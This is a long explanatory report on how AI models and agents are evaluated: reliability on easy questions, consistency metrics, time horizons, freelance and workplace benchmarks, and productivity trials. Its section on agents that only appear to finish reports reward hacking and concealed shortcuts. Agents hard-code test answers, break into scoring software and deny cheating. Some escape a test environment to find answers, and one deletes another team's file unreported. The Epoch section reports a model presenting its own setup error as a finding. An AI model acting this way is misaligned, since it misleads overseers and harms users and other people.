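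The researchers say the exam measures reliability on tasks selected to expose blind spots, so these scores don't mean that a leading model gets 2% to 4% of everyday easy questions wrong. They kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts, and they chose the variants in a similar way. However, 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers finished writing the prompts, so the selection didn't target those models' mistakes.

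Four people also attempted each original prompt, without a calculator or other tools, and the researchers kept only the families whose original prompt at least three of them solved. On those prompts, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models. In the larger pool of candidate prompts, three out of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. Nobody measured how often a person would get all 16 answers in a family right.

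### Counting and other visual errors

Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). More than half of the counting errors were near misses, such as answers that were off by one. Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, repeatedly led to errors.

This is partly because the exam contains many pictures, which appear in 58% of the families. Models did worse on those families. The top nine had family scores of 83% to 97% on text alone and 64% to 89% with pictures. People showed the opposite pattern, doing best on visual questions and worst on mathematics and rule-following. This makes a model's mistakes hard to anticipate, because the model is more likely to get a question wrong if it looks easy to a person.

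Extra reasoning helped far more with text than with pictures. Moving Gemini 4 Carbon from its low reasoning setting to its high one raised its family score on mathematics and rule-following from 55.1% to 97.5%, but raised its score on visual questions only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Writing out the steps lets a model catch a slip in arithmetic, but if it has misread the picture, the steps probably build on that mistake. More reasoning doesn't always raise the overall score either. Gemini 4 Neon's family score was 86.8% with an average of 787 tokens of reasoning and 85.8% with 9,852, a difference well within the margin of error.

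The models in these tests had no tools, so an agent that could enlarge part of a picture might count better. Most of the pictures also came from Google's image generator, which may have added oddities, although people found them easy enough to read.

### Changed wording and irrelevant details

Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the prompt families with any mistakes had mistakes in only one of the four prompts. A model that lacked the skill should have failed all four. The original prompts were about as hard as the variants, so the models hadn't simply learned a familiar version.

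Different models often failed the same prompt. In one family of four spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, compared with 11 wrong answers for the other three variants combined. The researchers had checked the prompt for ambiguity. Something about it must make it harder for models, but users can't easily see what. Because of these shared failures, asking a second company's model to check an answer offers less protection than one might hope.

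A model sometimes answers a familiar question instead of the one in the prompt. Given a well-known riddle with one crucial detail changed, it may give the answer to the original. Such mistakes, together with accepting a false premise, made up 8% of the wrong answers and under 1% of all attempts, though only some of the prompts could lead to them.

Details that don't matter can also mislead a model. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added one irrelevant clause to school mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total, but some models subtracted the five.

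The models of 2024 were much weaker than today's, so a drop that large is unlikely now. But newer models still don't always ignore what they should, such as the rejected suggestions described earlier. This may be partly because textbook problems seldom contain unnecessary numbers, so using every number usually works.

### Four parts of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure reliability separately from ability. They borrowed four ideas from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency means the system behaves the same way each time. Robustness means small changes and technical faults don't disrupt it. Predictability means its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail. Safety means its failures do little harm.

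The team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want refunds or changes to their bookings. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

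Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers also reworded each task in five ways, changed the format of the data and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. The table shows how they calculated the main scores, which run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of outcomes | (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed | 5 of 5 or 0 of 5 gives 1, and 4 of 5 gives 0.36 |
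| Robustness | Accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 | A fall from 80% to 72% gives 0.9 |
| Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and accuracy | A gap of 20 points gives 0.8 |
| Discrimination | Share of success-failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success | Random confidence gives about 0.5 |
| Safety | 1 minus the share of tasks with a violation times its average severity | Violations in 10% of tasks with a severity of 0.5 give 0.95 |

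The full consistency score also compares an agent's actions and costs between runs. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average.

Over the two years, accuracy climbed steadily, while overall reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Newer models also broke fewer safety rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Most models handled technical faults well, but many still did worse when the researchers reworded a request.

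Consistency remained low. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and their costs varied widely. Discrimination, which measures how well an agent's confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it worsened in some of the newest models. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, part of the project's online tracker, still listed the same conclusions in late November.

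Rabanser and colleagues discuss several ways their results could mislead. They used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and other scaffolds might give different results. A language model judged the safety violations. Their choice of measures is subjective. Readers also found a mistake in the formula for outcome consistency in an earlier version of the paper. A temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. Consistency isn't always desirable, since someone looking for ideas wants different answers each time.

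They also answer the objection that models will become reliable anyway once they are good enough. They agree that a model that is always right is always consistent, but current agents are far from always right. Two agents with the same accuracy can still differ in whether they fail on the same tasks every time or on different ones.

The consistency formula also gives a perfect 1 to an agent that always fails a task. A better model that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36 on that task, although any user would prefer it. A flat consistency score could therefore be partly a side effect of models starting to solve tasks they used to fail every time. This effect might also help explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers' explanation is that larger models have more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs vary more, and both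 explanations could be true.

### Does reliability lag behind ability?

METR's results seem to contradict the Princeton study. METR found that the length of tasks agents complete 80% of the time has grown about as fast as the length of tasks they complete half the time. If reliability were falling behind, the 80% length should have grown more slowly.

The two studies measure different things, however. An agent can reach an 80% success rate on tasks of a given length by always succeeding on four fifths of them and always failing the rest, or by having an 80% chance on each. METR's horizon is the same in both cases, but the Princeton consistency score is 1 in the first and about 0.36 in the second. So the 80% horizon can grow quickly while results on individual tasks remain just as erratic.

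When horizons at different success rates grow equally fast, reliability still lags behind ability, but the delay stays constant. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon, or roughly two and a half doublings. If horizons double every four months and the curve keeps its shape, models will complete tasks of a given length 80% of the time about ten months after they first complete them half the time. By the same extrapolation, reaching 99% takes nearly three years, though this depends on a part of the curve that METR hasn't measured.

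Results on easy questions also suggest that reliability is improving. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the gap between the family score and 100% shrank by about half from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, and by about half from Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2. All four models are newer than those in the Princeton study, so that study may have missed recent gains.

The claim that reliability has barely improved is therefore too strong if reliability means how often an agent completes a given task. The claim is better supported for discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates its correct results from its mistakes. Discrimination matters most when an agent works unattended. Suppose an agent handles 100 refunds and gets 10 wrong. If those 10 are among the 20 it is least confident about, a person can catch them all by checking those 20. If its confidence is unrelated to its mistakes, checking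 20 will catch two on average, and finding all 10 could mean checking nearly every refund.

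## From test scores to finished work

In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten professionals on 70.9% of the tasks in GDPval, its benchmark of office work. On the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, the same model did as well as the professional on 2.5%. In both tests, people compared the model's work with a professional's. The first score was a poor guide to the second, partly because GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while many freelance projects call for 3D models, animation or sound.

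### Why scores run ahead of usefulness

One cause of the evaluation gap between test scores and real use is that most benchmark tasks, like METR's, are tidy and come with complete instructions. Even a very long task can be tidy. The card-based video game Slay the Spire requires a long series of hard decisions, but its rules are fixed and every run ends in a win or a loss. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

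Real work usually comes with less information than a benchmark task. A manager might ask for "a chart for the newsletter". Someone who has worked there for a year knows the house style, which figures the manager distrusts and whom to ask about the rest. A model doesn't have this information unless someone writes it down, and often nobody has. Benchmark designers mostly choose tasks that don't depend on such knowledge, so their scores don't measure one of the main difficulties of a job.

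Designers also prefer tasks that a program can mark, because human experts are slow and expensive. Anything the program can't check has no effect on the score, so maintainers can reject code that passes every test.

Finally, developers train models towards the tests. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to teaching a high school student to the SAT, the American college entrance exam. It can happen without contamination, because a developer can have a model practise on thousands of similar questions without using the real ones. The model's score will then rise faster than its ability at work that doesn't resemble the test. Hong and colleagues add that designers often set a benchmark's difficulty to compare new models with older ones, not with people. A score of 60% on such a test therefore doesn't mean a model can do 60% of a person's job.

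### Freelance projects judged by people

The Remote Labor Index avoids most of these problems by using work that clients paid for. It has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects average $600 each and cover fields including architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis.

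An AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what the freelancer delivered and decide whether a paying client would accept the agent's version. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The figures below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which covers results up to July 2026.

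| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

When the benchmark came out in 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects successfully, so the top rate rose about sixfold in less than a year. The Decoder gives Fable 5's rate as 16.1%, or 35 successes out of 218, because evaluators had not judged the other 22 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Counting those 22 as failures would lower the rate to 14.6%. The 15.8% figure matches 38 successes out of 240, so the evaluators probably judged the rest later. With so few projects, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, far too small to explain the rise from 2.5%.

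The rise comes partly from better models and partly from a better setup, which the Center for AI Safety introduced for the three newest models. Each agent could work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer was satisfied or the money ran out. This is a reasonable way to find out what agents can do, but it means the table measures progress in models and setup together.

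The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, compared with an average price of $600. Most of Fable 5's attempts fail, so if it spent its full budget every time, each acceptable project would cost about $950 in computing. The actual cost is lower because many projects stayed under the limit, but a client would also have to pay someone to find out which results were acceptable.

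The failures are often visible only to someone who knows the trade. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a pointed oval stone instead of the rectangular one. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier models' versions, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. For a bathroom renovation, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the finished room, which it had made with an image generator. Its actual 3D model had no textures and was badly misshapen.

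The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an agent that opened both sets of files and decided whether to accept the AI's work. It adjusted the agent's strictness to match people's verdicts on four older models, then tested the agent on two newer ones.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models (used for the adjustment) | 3.3% | About 3% |
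| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but accepted two to three times as much of the newer models' work as it should have. To catch the faked bathroom, for example, it would have had to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect the shapes, and agents are still bad at operating such programs. Many newer benchmarks use a language model to mark open-ended work, and some of their scores may be too high for the same reason.

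Agents are getting better at using software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. If trouble using software caused many of the freelance failures, Astra should do better on those projects than the models in the table, which are all older.

The freelance results also limit what one can conclude from METR's time horizons, which rest on the finding that agents fail more often on longer tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, agents succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that had taken the freelancer longer. Agents can't yet transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they need only minutes for some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. An architect or a composer therefore can't infer much from a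 horizon of a work week in software.

### Epoch AI tests its own jobs

Employees rely on knowledge that builds up inside an organisation more than freelancers do, since freelancers start with little more than the client's brief. In February 2026 Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI tested the best agents of the time on this kind of work by giving them several tasks from his own job. The agents failed all of them, though Ho expected this to change by the end of the decade.

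In October the group repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with six models and 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design. Mantell and Stewart write that each model got roughly the context a new employee would get, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt per task and no help from people.

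Epoch's researchers scored the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. All the tasks still counted as failures, because Hong and colleagues would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision.

The leading models did best at coding and data analysis. In a pilot experiment, however, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but designed a graphic so crowded that it was hard to read. A human designer given the same task made a simple, clean chart.

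Hong and colleagues caution that 65% doesn't mean AI is two thirds of the way to doing the job, partly because the models may have met the easier requirements first. There is also an arithmetic reason. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and an agent has the same chance of meeting each one, independently of the others.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
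| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

An agent could improve from meeting 65% of requirements to meeting 90% and still hand in unacceptable work nearly nine times out of ten. Improving from 90% to 99% would make far more difference to its employer. Real requirements aren't independent or equally hard, but the pattern should hold for any work in which everything has to be right.

Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the group now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks that models already do well lowers the average score. If the chart task had stayed in as a twelfth task with a score of 100%, the leaders' average would have been about 68%.

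*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that no model yet met the standard for an employee. Those two models lead Epoch's own index of benchmark results, so this is a direct example of the evaluation gap. However, the finding comes only from Epoch, a small research organisation whose staff set the standard for their own jobs, which could have made them strict.

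### Agents' Last Exam and the choice of work

Agents' Last Exam, from the University of California, Berkeley, covers a much wider range of jobs. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* reported in July 2026 that popular models had scored below 25% in tests covering more than 50 industries. Today's best agents may well score higher, because the result predates GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, and agents' success rate on freelance projects roughly doubled from one Claude model to the next this year.

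A broad average like this depends on which jobs go into it. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise Agents' Last Exam and GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. They argue that AI's effects will be concentrated in a few fields, and that for many tasks it already isn't worth paying for the best model. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, law, biology and cybersecurity. It deliberately leaves out government and real estate.

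That is a sensible way to compare the leading models, and the results can be surprising. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, came first on GDPx overall but did poorly at software engineering. But leaving out the fields where AI matters least would greatly overestimate how much of the economy's work AI could do. Agents' Last Exam is closer to the right test for that.

### How much faster people work with AI

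Most people who use AI in their jobs work alongside it rather than handing over whole tasks, so a model that fails on its own may still save them time. But the best-known experiment on this found that using AI made people slower.

In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They accepted less than half of the code the AI suggested, and checking and correcting it took time. Their familiarity with the projects also left less for an assistant to add.

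The result is now often quoted out of context. It applied to the models of early 2025 and to people working on familiar code. METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with more programmers and newer tools, but had problems with participation. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and that others held back tasks on which they expected AI to help a lot.

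This could hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take four hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to one hour each and doesn't help with the others, so the total falls from 40 hours to 25. But if the programmer submits only the five tasks AI doesn't help with, to avoid the risk of having to do the others by hand, the experiment finds no effect.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. Some programmers now ran several agents at once, so the time they spent on each task was hard to measure. If someone finishes two tasks in the same two hours, recording two hours for each would miss half the gain.

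In the raw data, programmers who returned from the first experiment took 18% less time with AI and new participants took 4% less, but the margin of error for both groups included zero. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the real gain was probably larger, because the missing tasks were the ones on which AI would have helped most.

In November 2026 METR piloted a study design in which no participant has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the pilot, which randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. With Fable 5, participants took about 4.4 hours to match the result that others reached in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

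Everyone did the same task, so nobody could leave out the tasks on which AI helps most. Counting only people's active time also removes some of the confusion caused by agents working in the background. But the pilot compares two models, so it can't show how much faster people work with either one than without AI. The task was also close to ideal for AI, because a script's running time can be measured directly. The same comparison on a task like Epoch's graphic design might show a much smaller speed-up.

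Counting what people produce can't replace such trials. Anthropic has said that its contributors add eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this means individual researchers are more than twice as productive, but much less than eight times. When code takes less effort to write, people also write code that wouldn't have been worth their time before, so the extra code adds less value than the code they would have written anyway.

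### Agents that only appear to finish

Agents sometimes hand in unfinished work as finished. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that converts Roman numerals, and the tests cover only IV, IX and XL. An agent could pass every test by writing a function that returns 4, 9 and 40 for those inputs and can't convert any other numeral.

Britain's AI Security Institute calls this cheating, which it defines as reaching a goal through a shortcut that the task forbids or was not meant to allow. The label doesn't necessarily imply an intention to deceive. Other forms include searching the web for existing solutions and breaking into the test software to see how it calculates the score. Reinforcement learning can accidentally encourage all of these, since a trick that always passes earns more reward than honest attempts that sometimes fail.

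When the institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most didn't admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). The same month, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

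In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Most of the figures below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
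| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario where an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. Anyone who checked only the free space would have thought the job was done.

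The differences at the top of the table may not mean much, because a single scenario could account for them. A model that cheated in one fifth of the runs of one scenario, and never in the other 24, would have a rate of 0.8%. If it cheated in every run there, its rate would be 4%. The gap between the leaders and the models that cheat in over half of their runs is much too large for one scenario to explain. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst of the 20, had nearly tied with GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, one of the coding benchmarks described earlier. This doesn't show that Gemini cheated on DeepSWE, but it is a good reason to check how a model got its score before paying for the model.

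Rates in ordinary use could be lower, because many everyday tasks offer no tempting shortcut. They could also be higher, because models may behave better when they recognise a test. METR has found that recent models are increasingly able to recognise tests of their behaviour, often because something about the setting looks fake.

### Taste, or the hard last part?

Ethan Mollick, a professor, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" and argues that the remaining unevenness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which makes it harder to describe (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026).

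In the best example, Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a course as an enjoyable website about poetry. The poet W. H. Auden had taught the course at the University of Michigan in 1941, with 6,000 pages of reading. The model wrote material on all 35 major works and used other agents to check its claims against the sources. Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was an accurate but joyless 15-week course with tests, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model also explained the rhythm of poems very confidently without considering what Auden had written about them. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but noticed none of them by itself.

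If Mollick is right, mistakes that a fact-checker could find should keep disappearing, and most remaining complaints should be about taste and judgment. People who know what they want could then get professional work out of an AI with a few rounds of comments. Mollick's test of Fable as an entrepreneur fits this prediction. Fable came up with a plausible business that would tell equipment salespeople about upcoming park and water projects. Mollick wouldn't have trusted it to run the business alone but suspected that a few hours of human work a week could be enough.

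Others, including Hong and colleagues, put more weight on the need for a person to find and fix every mistake before unfinished work is useful. On this view, the last part of a job is the hardest to automate. Average scores can rise for years while employers hand over very few whole tasks to AI, and economic effects will lag behind the benchmarks. Employers should then hand over each task fairly suddenly, when AI output becomes good enough to use without repair. Progress may also be slowest in this last part, because reinforcement learning works best on results that a program can check, and models still lag in METR's tests of judgment.

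The evidence so far supports the second view for work that an AI does alone. AI models still make simple errors. Fable 5.2 gets some easy questions about pictures wrong every time, and a basic setup mistake, the token limit, spoiled GPT-6 Astra's experiment. Mollick also relied partly on other AI models to check the Auden website, and different models often make the same mistakes.

Mollick's view looks stronger for people who work with AI. An expert who immediately sees that a website is dull loses very little time to that fault, but someone who knew nothing about Auden might not have questioned the explanations of the poems. The time AI saves therefore depends on how quickly its user can spot faults, which none of these benchmarks measures. METR could measure this by running its new kind of trial on work that needs taste and timing how long people take to turn the AI's first attempt into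 something a client would accept.
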